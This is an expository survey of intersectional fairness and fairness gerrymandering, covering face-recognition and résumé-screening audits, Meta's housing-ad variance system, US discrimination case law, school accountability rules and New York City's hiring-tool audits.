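Averages over one attribute would have revealed a disparity. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, and about 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people. But these averages would have understated how concentrated the errors were among darker-skinned women, because the two attributes interacted strongly. Microsoft's gap in error rates between women and men was 14.8 points among darker-skinned people and 1.7 points among lighter-skinned people.

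All three companies in the first audit improved most on darker-skinned women, the group that audit had publicized. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for that group in 2019, so publicity probably contributed to the improvement. But the second audit used the same portraits and four subgroups, so it is weak evidence about people the first audit had not measured, such as older people or people from other regions.

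### Language models that score résumés

In a résumé audit, researchers give a model otherwise similar applications under names that suggest different races and genders. An, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, 2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models tended to give women higher scores than equally qualified men, and many gave Black men lower scores than comparable white men. With a fixed cut-off score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

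Averaging scores by race would have partly hidden the penalty for Black men, because Black women's higher scores offset some of it. Averaging by gender would have shown that men scored lower, but not that Black men scored lowest. This case is closer to fairness gerrymandering than Gender Shades is, although the scores only partly cancel out and, as far as is known, nobody trained these models to equalize scores by race.

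In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. Yet in comparisons between Black women and Black men, they favoured the women's names 67% of the time and the men's 15%. An employer who looked only at gender would have concluded that women needed protection, and a correction for all women could have increased the disadvantage for Black men.

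*Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) reports a small laboratory test in which an open model predicted people's incomes from census records. A second model had reworded each question in the supposed style of a particular group. Accuracy was 75% for the Black male style, 60% for the Black female style and 70% for both white styles. If the four styles are equally common, the average gap is 2.5 points by race and 7.5 by gender, which hides a 15-point gap between the Black male and Black female styles. The wording was a model's imitation of how each group speaks, so these figures may have little bearing on real users.

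These experiments show how a model responds to names or phrasing. They include no data on employers' decisions, and an employer might use the same model with different instructions, a different cut-off or a human reviewer.

### Coarse race categories in medicine

A listed group can also be too broad. US hospitals often record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse Race Data Conceals Disparities in Clinical Risk Score Performance*, used records of about 418,000 emergency department visits that gave patients' backgrounds in more detail. They compared the performance of five risk scores across 26 narrower groups, for three outcomes and on four metrics. Performance often varied more within a broad category than between broad categories.

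An auditor who compared only broad race categories could find that a risk score performed almost equally well across them, even if it was much less accurate for some narrower groups within them. This resembles hidden stratification, except that the subgroups lie within a race category rather than a diagnosis. It also nearly fits the strict definition of fairness gerrymandering, but no one had optimized the scores for parity between the broad categories. Movva and colleagues found that outcome rates, patients' characteristics and the relation between the two all varied among the narrower groups. These differences are enough to explain uneven performance without any fairness rule.

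### Meta's housing advertisements

The clearest case of a deployed optimizer held to a group metric is Meta's system for choosing who sees housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. The US government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled within a week.

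The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) bars advertisers from choosing audiences by any of the seven protected classes it defines, but it requires Meta to even out ad delivery only by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Meta built the Variance Reduction System for this purpose. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

"Variance" here is not the statistical quantity. An advertisement's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Meta weights these people by how many advertisements they saw and calculates each group's share. It then calculates each group's share of the impressions, or showings, of the advertisement itself. The variance is

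½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

If women and men each make up half of the eligible audience but women receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Meta calculates one figure for men and women and another for four racial categories: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

The targets set the percentage of housing advertisements that must stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. They rose in stages during 2023. The table gives the final targets and the results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

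| Attribute | Variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse also recalculated the results assuming that every advertisement with doubtful data had failed, and the figures still exceeded the targets.

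### What the housing metric leaves free

The settlement measures sex and race separately, so it is a marginal fairness rule. If Meta showed an advertisement only to the Black men and white women in an evenly divided audience, as in the original example of fairness gerrymandering, the variances for sex and race would both be zero and the advertisement would pass.

Guidehouse could not have detected this, because for each advertisement Meta sends it one set of counts by sex and another by estimated race, with no counts for combinations of the two. If an advertisement's impressions went 50% to women and 15% to Black people, Black women's share could be anything from zero to 15%. New York City's audit law for hiring tools does require figures for combinations of sex and race.

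The metric also protects small groups weakly, much as gamma-unfairness does. If African Americans make up 10% of the eligible audience and receive no impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, which is within the looser limit. The "other" category combines Asian Americans, Native Americans and everyone else outside the three named groups. Guidehouse gave this category a target share of 5% in the artificial population it used to check Meta's calculations. At that share, an advertisement could exclude the whole category and still satisfy the 5% limit. Meta could also move impressions between groups inside the category without changing the variance.

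Whether the system uses this freedom depends on how it works. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's design. Advertisements compete in an automatic auction for each opportunity to appear, and the system changes a housing advertisement's bid. One trained controller handles sex and another handles race. Neither is given the user's sex or race. Each receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and the direction in which the advertisement's delivery is currently uneven, then votes on whether to raise the bid. If the votes are tied, the system does not raise it.

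With two controllers, the bid rises only when both vote for it. In a constructed example, each of the four combinations of race and sex again makes up a quarter of the audience, and both controllers identify users correctly. At first, Black women get 15% of impressions, Black men 25%, white women 25% and white men 35%. Women and Black people are both underserved, since each group gets 40% of impressions but makes up half the audience. The sex controller votes for women and the race controller for Black people, so only Black women get both votes. If the system raises Black women's share until women and Black people each reach 50%, and the other shares shrink in proportion, the result is as follows.

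| | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of audience | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Impressions before | 15% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Impressions after | 29% | 21% | 21% | 29% |

Black women gain and both variances fall to zero, but Black men and white women, who had exactly their share, now have less. In practice, the controllers can only estimate people's groups from their behaviour, and many other advertisements compete in each auction. The effect could therefore be much weaker or absent, and nobody has published the counts needed to check.

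Timmaraju and colleagues report results only for sex and race separately. In a two-week test on live traffic, the better of two versions reduced the number of advertisements above the 10% limit by 76% for sex and 54% for race. In simulation, the reductions were 92% and 68%. The researchers attribute the smaller live reductions to the overhead of running the system live and to imperfections in the simulator.

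Meta could measure combinations of sex and race. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal areas, so it could estimate race separately for the men and the women who saw an advertisement. These estimates would be noisier than those for the whole audience, because each count would cover fewer people and Meta adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

### An independent test of the housing system

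Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system as ordinary advertisers, without access to Meta's data. They ran each advertisement twice, each time for a day with a $20 budget, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Withholding the label from a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six advertisements for other things, including a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. They uploaded audience lists of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers arranged the lists so that they could infer it from location.

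They ran 36 such pairs, 18 to measure variance by race and 18 to measure variance by sex. The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

Imana and colleagues could not observe the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This makes those advertisements look close to the target almost by construction. The test is good evidence that the system makes delivery more uniform across advertisements, but weaker evidence that it brings delivery close to the true eligible shares.

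The system made delivery more even, but it reduced the number of different people who saw an advertisement by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. For the hair product, both of the groups being compared lost viewers in four of six pairs. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, which the settlement permits because it sets no minimum for the number of people reached. The settlement's measure also counts impressions instead of people, so delivery is perfectly equal if an advertiser reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times.

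Another gap in the targets is that they count every advertisement equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements, whose sizes they assume resemble those of housing advertisements. The target for race allows 19% of the larger advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. If these were the largest 19% in the sample, they would account for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta has exploited this. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since advertisements with over 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the full set did, but that category treats an advertisement with 2,000 impressions the same as one with two million.

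Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advertisement under each label. Black users received 60–65% of the impressions without the system, 55–60% under the job and credit labels, and 43–44% under the housing label. This comparison used one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the system changed delivery much less where no target applied.

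Imana and colleagues also divided each $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, this reached more Black, white, male and female users than Meta's system did. Balance therefore did not require the higher cost of Meta's system. Giving each subgroup its own budget also prevents an advertiser from spending nothing on Black women. It does not guarantee equal impressions, however, and the published results give totals by race and by sex, not for the four combinations.

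### MCGrad in production

Meta uses a different method, MCGrad, for many other models. This multicalibration method, which did well on unlisted groups in public datasets, runs on hundreds of the company's models and makes over a million predictions per second. The paper *MCGrad* reports that many engineers struggled to say which groups a model should protect. An engineer therefore gives the method only a set of features, such as age and country, and it looks for groups defined by those features whose scores are wrong.

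It adjusts the log-odds of each score through repeated rounds of small decision trees, and stops when another round would not lower the loss on held-out data. If the first round does not lower that loss, it leaves the original model unchanged.

On one of Meta's platforms, MCGrad's developers compared it with Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores along a single S-shaped curve. MCGrad was significantly better on 24 of 27 models in live tests, and Meta put the MCGrad versions of those 24 into use. On a second platform, the developers compared more than 120 models with and without MCGrad. It improved log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened, in 88.7% of them and in 80.3% of a later set of 65 models.

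These results imply that many of the original models had systematic errors. Let f be the original score, y the outcome and h the total correction to the log-odds. Log loss is a convex function of the log-odds with slope f − y, so a correction that lowers the average loss by Δ must satisfy

E[h × (y − f)] ≥ Δ.

The features and the original score could predict the direction in which outcomes differed from scores. That might mean only that every score was a little too high. On the second platform, the median model's overall calibration error fell by 54%, so part of the improvement there probably came from correcting errors common to everyone.

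The first platform gives better evidence of errors in subgroups. Its original models already used Platt scaling, which removes a simple overall bias. MCGrad also improved how well 24 of the 27 models ranked positive cases above negative ones. Applying the same increasing function to every score cannot change their order, so MCGrad must have adjusted some people's scores differently from those of others with the same or similar original scores.

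The sizes of these subgroup errors are unknown because the production results cover only overall performance. A modest improvement in log loss can come from correcting a large error in a small group. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who all scored 0.5, a subgroup of 200 had a true rate of 0.7 and everyone else had a rate of 0.45. Correcting both errors lowers log loss by 3%. The median improvement on the second platform was 1.4%, which could come from correcting a serious error for a few people or a slight one for many.

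The results also do not show that the affected people belonged to protected groups. A region of the feature space might consist of people who use an old phone or log in at night. Meta adopted the method mainly for performance, and its engineers would not accept a correction that made standard measures of accuracy worse. The original models did not have to meet a standard for any chosen list of groups, so their errors resulted from neglect rather than gerrymandering. Meta's experience does suggest that searching for subgroups can be commercially worthwhile when the rule is calibration, because correcting their scores also makes the model more accurate. Meeting a parity rule, such as the one for housing advertisements, does not bring that benefit.

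### The limits of outside audits

An outside auditor can often show that an input changes a result without learning why. By randomly assigning names to résumés, an auditor can show that the name affects the score, but not which part of the model's training is responsible. Imana and colleagues could switch Meta's system on and off, but they could not see the bids. To keep the two copies of each advertisement from competing with each other, they also had to use different audiences, so other advertisers may have caused some of the difference between the copies.

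Intent is even harder to establish from results. If large advertisements failed the variance limits more often than small ones, Meta might have chosen to exempt them, or the system might work less well on them. An investigator could not tell which from the counts alone and would need design documents, internal tests or testimony. The settlement did not resolve the question either, since it made no finding of liability.

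Audits of this kind cannot cover groups for which nobody has data. Imana and colleagues could build balanced audiences because North Carolina's voter records list race and gender, but they tested only Black and white users. Guidehouse's measure of balance by sex excludes impressions shown to people whose sex is unknown, and its measure of balance by race excludes those shown to people whose race Meta cannot estimate. The complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability and familial status, but the compliance reports contain no figures for any of them, so the reports would not show whether a wheelchair user or a single mother had stopped seeing housing advertisements.

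## Schools, employers and courts under group-based rules

US courts, schools and employers worked under rules about listed groups long before Meta agreed to variance targets for housing advertisements. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and courts have argued for decades about whether it protects people mistreated because of two of these characteristics together. A 2002 law judged schools by the test results of listed groups of pupils. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish figures by sex and race for automated hiring tools.

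### A claim that fell between two groups

Five Black women who worked for General Motors in St Louis sued the company after a round of layoffs in the 1970s. Crenshaw (1989) recounts in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and that every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoffs. The company dismissed its most recent hires first, a rule that mentioned neither race nor sex but did the most harm to the people the company had kept out the longest.

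In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division* (1976), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to hear a claim on behalf of Black women as a distinct group. The plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The court feared that protected classes formed by "permutation and combination" would open a Pandora's box. General Motors had hired women before 1964, all of them white, so the court saw no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could perpetuate. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company.

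This test is weaker than marginal fairness because it requires only that the company hired women, not that it hired them at the same rate as men. An employer that hired only Black men and white women would pass. But General Motors had not arranged its hiring to pass, since it began excluding Black women before Title VII existed. The case is evidence that a rule applied to one attribute at a time can miss a harmed subgroup, but it is not evidence of gaming.

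The court's worry about the number of possible groups has some basis. Title VII's five characteristics can be combined in 26 ways, and each combination covers many groups. An auditor who has to search all of them faces a hard computational problem. A court doesn't have to search, because the plaintiffs name the subgroup and bring the evidence. Their claim is similar to an auditor's certificate of unfairness, which identifies a subgroup that anyone can then check.

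On appeal in 1977, the Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the layoff claim for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just ruled that Title VII protects neutral seniority systems even if they perpetuate discrimination from before the Act. That ruling would also have defeated a similar claim by Black men or white women, although *Lam's Legacy*, a student article in the *California Law Review*, treats the appeal as a rejection of combined claims.

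Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality" in the 1989 article, also points out that courts treat combined claims inconsistently. White men who sue for reverse discrimination typically combine race and sex too. If they had to argue the two separately, the employer could answer that it treated white women well, so race was not the problem, and that it treated Black men well, so sex was not the problem either. Crenshaw found no court that had rejected a white man's claim on this ground.

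### The cost of a narrow group

Recognizing Black women as a separate group does not always help them. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated by race and sex when promoting workers. Crenshaw reports who held the company's better jobs between 1976 and 1979.

| Group | Share of first-level supervisors | Share of top five labour grades |
|---|---|---|
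| White men | 70.3–76.8% | 77.9–85.3% |
| Black men | 8.9–10.9% | 3.3–8.0% |
| White women | 1.8–3.3% | 0–1.4% |
| Black women | 0–2.2% | 0% |

The gap between men and women was very large, but Moore had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. The court doubted that she could represent white women, so it refused to let her sue on behalf of all women. That left only the statistics on Black women as evidence. The court then counted only the Black women it considered qualified, and noted that promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have brought their share up to the expected level. It did not accept so small a shortfall as proof of discrimination.

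Small samples do make discrimination hard to detect statistically. If chance alone would produce two Black women supervisors on average, there would be none about 14% of the time. Fairness researchers face the same problem with small subgroups, and weighting by group size, as gamma-unfairness does, is one response. But in Moore's case much larger samples were available, and the court had ruled them out.

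In *Payne v. Travenol*, a narrowly defined group left Black men without a remedy. Two Black women sued a pharmaceutical company on behalf of all its Black employees at one plant. A Black man had sued with them but withdrew before the trial for religious reasons. The court feared a conflict of interest between Black women and Black men, so it limited the case to Black women. It then found extensive discrimination against Black employees in general at the plant, but awarded back pay and seniority only to the women.

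Crenshaw anticipates the objection that it is inconsistent to criticize one court for treating Black women as too similar to other women and another for treating them as too different. She replies that Black women may suffer the discrimination white women face, the discrimination Black men face, both, or a kind directed only at Black women. She compares this to an accident at a road junction, where the cars may have come from any direction or from several. A rule that requires victims to name one driver before they receive help will leave some without it.

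This is a reason for a fairness rule to check the broad groups and their intersections together. Kim and colleagues likewise included both marginal groups and subgroups in training, though for statistical reasons.

### Later cases on combined grounds

In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit took the opposite view to the court in St Louis. Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied several times for promotion at a non-profit organization in Texas. Every post had gone to a man or a non-Black woman. The trial court rejected her race claim because the latest post had gone to a Black man, and her sex claim partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory positions.

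The appeals court agreed that there was no race discrimination against Black people generally, but it sent the combined claim back for a proper hearing. It held that good treatment of Black men and white women is irrelevant when a plaintiff alleges discrimination against Black women. Title VII forbids discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex "or" national origin, and the judges read "or" as covering any or all of these. They also relied on earlier rulings that an employer may not single out married women or mothers of young children. They reasoned that it would be strange for the law to protect those subgroups of women but not Black women, when race is itself a forbidden ground.

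In *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), the Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to a search for a single post. Maivan Clech Lam, a woman of Vietnamese and French descent, was one of about 100 applicants to direct a law school's programme in Pacific and Asian legal studies. She was one of four finalists when the faculty cancelled the search. The lower court ruled for the university without a trial, in part because the dean had shown interest in an Asian man and the faculty later offered the job to a white woman. Judge Reinhardt criticized this "almost mathematical treatment" of racism and sexism as separate quantities. There was also direct evidence of bias, including testimony that a senior professor was prejudiced against women and Asians. The appeals court ordered a trial over the first search but upheld the judgment for the university on a second search.

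The opinion also suggests a way around Moore's problem. According to *Lam's Legacy*, the court wrote in a footnote that good treatment of Black men cannot disprove discrimination against a Black woman, but that bad treatment of Black men can help to prove it. A plaintiff from a small group could then use evidence from larger groups without their successes counting against the claim. Some courts have since extended the decision to combinations that include age or disability, while others still separate race from sex. *Lam's Legacy* notes that the Supreme Court has never directly ruled on whether Title VII allows combined claims.

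Courts took longer to accept claims that combine grounds from different statutes. In *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), the Tenth Circuit revived former employees' claim that a company's firings had a disproportionate effect by sex and age, but upheld the dismissal of their claim of intentional discrimination under Title VII. It was the first federal appeals court to accept sex-plus-age claims under Title VII, according to *Tenth Circuit Ruled in Favor of Sex-Plus-Age Claims of Discrimination* (2021).

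Plaintiffs with combined claims have won less often. In *Multiple Disadvantages*, Best, Edelman and colleagues (2011) coded a random sample of about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. In 18% of the cases, the plaintiff alleged discrimination on more than one of four grounds: race, sex, age and national origin. After adjusting for factors such as the type of court and the plaintiff's occupation, the researchers found that these plaintiffs were half as likely to win as those who alleged a single ground.

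It's unclear how much of this difference the legal rules caused. The researchers counted any case with two such grounds as a combined claim, so the category includes plaintiffs who listed several grounds in the hope that one would succeed. Most disputes never produce an opinion. Best and colleagues cite estimates that 5% of perceived employment discrimination leads to a court filing and that almost 60% of federal discrimination cases settle.

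### A fair total as a defence

Connecticut required state employees to pass a written exam before they could become permanent supervisors. Black candidates passed much less often than white candidates. Some of those who failed sued, and before the trial the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed. The figures come from the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), except for the white pass rate and the last row, which are calculated from the other figures.

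| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sat the examination | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 54% | about 79% |
| Promoted, as a share of all candidates | 22.9% | 13.5% |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | about 42% | about 17% |

Connecticut argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the final result should decide the case. Its lawyer acknowledged that one component of the process had an adverse impact on Black candidates but said the process as a whole did not. Black candidates had done better than white ones in the final result. But the roughly 22 Black candidates who failed the examination could not be promoted, however favorably the state treated those who passed.

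The Court rejected the defence five to four. Title VII protects "any individual", and the majority held that favouring some employees of a race does not entitle an employer to discriminate against others of that race. The state could still win by showing that the examination measured skills a supervisor needs.

This is the closest US law comes to a general rule against fairness gerrymandering, but it divides the process into steps rather than the population into smaller groups. The Court compared Black and white pass rates at the examination. It did not treat everyone who failed as a protected group, which would have ruled out any examination. An employer with equal pass rates by race and by sex at every step could therefore satisfy this comparison and still fail most Black women. Only a claim that combines race and sex, like the one in *Jefferies*, covers that case.

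### Listed groups in schools

The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required US states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to set a target for the share who passed. A school had to meet the target for all its pupils together and for each listed group: the major racial and ethnic groups, poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. A school failed if any one of these groups missed the target. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils faced escalating penalties for repeated failure.

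Holding schools to a target for each group resembles the worst-group objective more than a parity rule, since a school could not pass by lowering the results of its better-off pupils. The groups were still marginal, each defined by a single attribute. A school was accountable for its Black pupils and for its pupils with disabilities, but not for Black pupils with disabilities as a separate group. States published results for girls and boys but did not hold schools to a target for either.

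Each state also chose a minimum size, below which a group's results did not count separately. The minimum ranged from 5 pupils in Maryland to 50 or more in some other states. Pass rates are unreliable in small groups. If each pupil has a 50% chance of passing, the pass rate in a group of 30 has a standard error of 9 percentage points. But a higher minimum also means that fewer schools can fail because of one group's results, and the states that set the minimum wanted fewer failing schools.

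In 2006 the Associated Press calculated that schools were leaving out the scores of about 1.9 million pupils, or one in 14, when reporting results by race. These pupils still counted in their schools' overall results. The omissions affected fewer than 2% of white pupils but about 10% of Black and Hispanic pupils and nearly half of American Indian pupils. In the previous two years, nearly two dozen states had obtained federal permission to exempt larger groups from separate reporting. Any sensible minimum group size would have excluded some of these pupils, so the total does not measure gaming, but it does show that a size limit applied equally to every group excludes mostly minority pupils.

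Schools could also change who sat the test. In the 1990s, Texas judged schools by the pass rates of racial groups and poor pupils, but left some pupils, such as those in special education, out of the count. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback (2006) compared how exemption rates changed across groups within the same school as the incentives changed, and found a moderate amount of strategic exemption. No Child Left Behind later limited this tactic by requiring schools to test at least 95% of each listed group.

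### The pass mark

A different kind of gaming exploits the measure itself and would occur even if the law had listed no groups. A pass rate gives a school credit only when a pupil crosses the pass mark. If the mark is 60, raising one pupil from 58 to 60 improves the school's pass rate as much as raising another from 20 to 60 and takes far less teaching, while raising a pupil from 20 to 50 doesn't improve it at all.

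Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this effect in Chicago. They compared fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, when the results first had consequences under the new law, with fifth-graders who had similar third-grade scores and took it the year before. Scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest fifth did no better, and the evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. An earlier reform in Chicago, which also set a pass mark, had produced a similar pattern.

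The Chicago results are mainly evidence of neglect, since the weakest pupils gained little while others gained more. Those pupils were an unlisted subgroup of every listed group. Adding more groups by race or disability would not have changed the incentive much, because each new group would have had its own pupils far below the mark. Giving credit for every pupil's progress would address the problem directly. Similarly, an auditor of a classifier has to determine whether a disparity persists because the list omits a group or because the chosen rate leaves out part of what happens to people.

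The federal government began granting waivers from No Child Left Behind in 2012, and many states then merged several small groups into one "super subgroup". The merged group met the minimum size in more schools, but one group's good results could now hide another's bad ones. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in December 2015, again requires separate results for each major group. It lets each state set the minimum size, which must be the same for every group. Most states have chosen a number between 10 and 30. A 2016 federal regulation would have made states justify anything above 30, but Congress cancelled it the following year.

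### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, avoids one weakness of the school rules by requiring figures for intersections of groups. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The summary must give an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The auditor calculates this ratio by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category.

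Suppose a tool selects 40% of Black men and white women but only 10% of Black women and white men. If the four groups are equally common among applicants, the impact ratios for sex alone and for race alone are all 1. The combined table would make the disparity visible, with a ratio of 0.25 for Black women. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish this table and keep using the tool. Other laws, including Title VII, would still apply.

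The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate. But the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the category, not their share of the data. In a pool of 50,000 applicants, a category of 900 falls below the limit, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of less than two percentage points. In a pool of 200, a category of five people is above the limit, but its ratio is almost meaningless. A minimum count, like the one for schools, would be a better way to exclude unreliable ratios.

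The law also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This makes small categories easier to measure, but averaging across employers can hide a disparity at one of them.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that description, and an outsider cannot easily check. Employers with poor ratios have the most reason to decide that it does not, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture.

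The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The rule covered the right groups, but it achieved little while employers could decide whether it applied to them and the city rarely checked.

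### When the measured party chooses the groups

Schools and New York employers had to use a list of groups that someone else had written, but a company that publishes its own fairness report may choose both the groups and the measures. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call the abuse of this choice fairness hacking and describe two forms of it, both of which leave unfavourable results out of the report. The company can keep a single measure and add or remove attributes until the results look acceptable, or it can keep the attributes and look for a measure by which the system seems fair.

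They model the idea on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and publishes only the one that gives a statistically significant result. A researcher usually wants a significant result, but a company may want to find no significant difference between groups, and a critic of the company may want to find one.

When statisticians make many comparisons, they demand stronger evidence for each one, which protects a company from false accusations. This also makes a real disparity harder to establish, so it does not guard against a company that wants to find none. Margins of error help more, because they distinguish a small gap from one the data cannot measure. Meding and Hagendorff also recommend remedies from scientific publishing, such as registering the planned analysis with a neutral party beforehand and reporting every result. They consider the remedies for a selective choice of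 measures much less developed.

Honest disagreement over fairness measures can look like fairness hacking from outside. Meding and Hagendorff call Northpointe's defence of COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that they cannot say ProPublica or Northpointe did it intentionally. Each had a defensible reason for its choice of measure. Fairness gerrymandering, by contrast, requires no selective reporting, because a company can publish every figure the rule demands without any of them showing the harmed subgroup. An independent list of groups is only a partial safeguard, since audits can also be manipulated.

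### People, organizations and training algorithms

Group averages follow the same arithmetic in a factory, a school and a classifier, so this part of the institutional record applies to machine learning without any assumption about motives.

The behaviour of schools and employers is a less direct guide to how training algorithms behave, because people can read a rule before they are measured and can change the measurement itself. States raised the minimum group size, Texas schools exempted pupils, and New York employers could decide that the audit law did not cover their tools. An ordinary training algorithm can do none of this, because its developer fixes the groups, the data and the loss. It also has no information about the coming audit or the rule's purpose.

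People also have reasons not to game a rule as much as they could. A teacher may spend an afternoon with a pupil who has no chance of passing, because the teacher cares about the pupil or would be ashamed not to. This may partly explain why the strategic exemptions in Texas were only moderate. A training algorithm has no such reasons, and will reduce its loss even slightly at an unlisted group's expense if its search finds a way. Experience with schools could therefore overstate how many ways an algorithm has to get around a rule and understate how thoroughly it uses the one it has.

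In deployed systems, the algorithm exploits whatever the objective leaves unconstrained, while the organization that trains it negotiates the objective, as Meta did in its settlement, and decides which results to publish. Better training methods can limit what the algorithm exploits, but the organization's choices require outside rules about who sets the groups, who holds the data and who checks the results.

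## Arguments about which groups should count and whether this is gaming

An outside body that sets the groups for a fairness rule needs a reason to choose some groups over others. It can't get that reason from measurement, because an auditor can only measure groups that someone has already chosen to examine. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any choice of groups can be principled. It is also unclear whether an optimizer that exploits the choice is "gaming" the rule.

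### Endless splitting or an arbitrary stop

Kong (2022) argues in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that requiring parity across intersectional subgroups leads to a dilemma. Suppose a company trains a hiring program on 25 years of applications and finds it biased against Asian women. The company can require equal hiring rates for every combination of race and gender, but age, disability, first language and attributes that nobody thinks of as protected may also have affected who succeeded there. Kong imagines that Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities usually did well at the company, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees usually did not. The program would learn to prefer the visa holders, and the company would have to decide whether the citizens need protection too or whether their poor record is a coincidence.

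If the company keeps splitting groups, 30 yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion subgroups, and eventually each subgroup is one person. Giving every individual the same chance would be a lottery, and Kong doubts that this would specifically address bias against women of colour. If the company stops earlier, someone has to decide where. Kong argues that this brings back fairness gerrymandering, because a rule that covers race and gender but omits class and disability is open to the same criticism as a rule that covers only race. Kong also does not accept the law's list as a natural stopping point, since the idea of protecting people by sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new.

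The computational part of this argument is now weaker, because Němeček and colleagues have since done exact searches over classes even larger than the billion subgroups Kong treats as impractical to check. The small number of people in each subgroup is a harder limit to overcome. The charge of arbitrariness is more serious, but omitting disability from the list only makes gerrymandering possible, and whether it happens depends on how the classifier treats disabled people.

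### What statistics on attributes leave out

Kong also objects that these statistics miss what intersectionality is about. For Crenshaw and later writers, it concerns how systems of oppression such as racism and sexism combine, and attributes such as race and gender matter because of how those systems treat the people who have them. A high error rate for Black women shows that a face recognition program works poorly for them, but not why. Kong suggests that the workers who collect the training images may pick mostly white and male faces without realizing it, and that engineering teams with few Black women may not notice the imbalance. Equalizing the error rates would not change these conditions.

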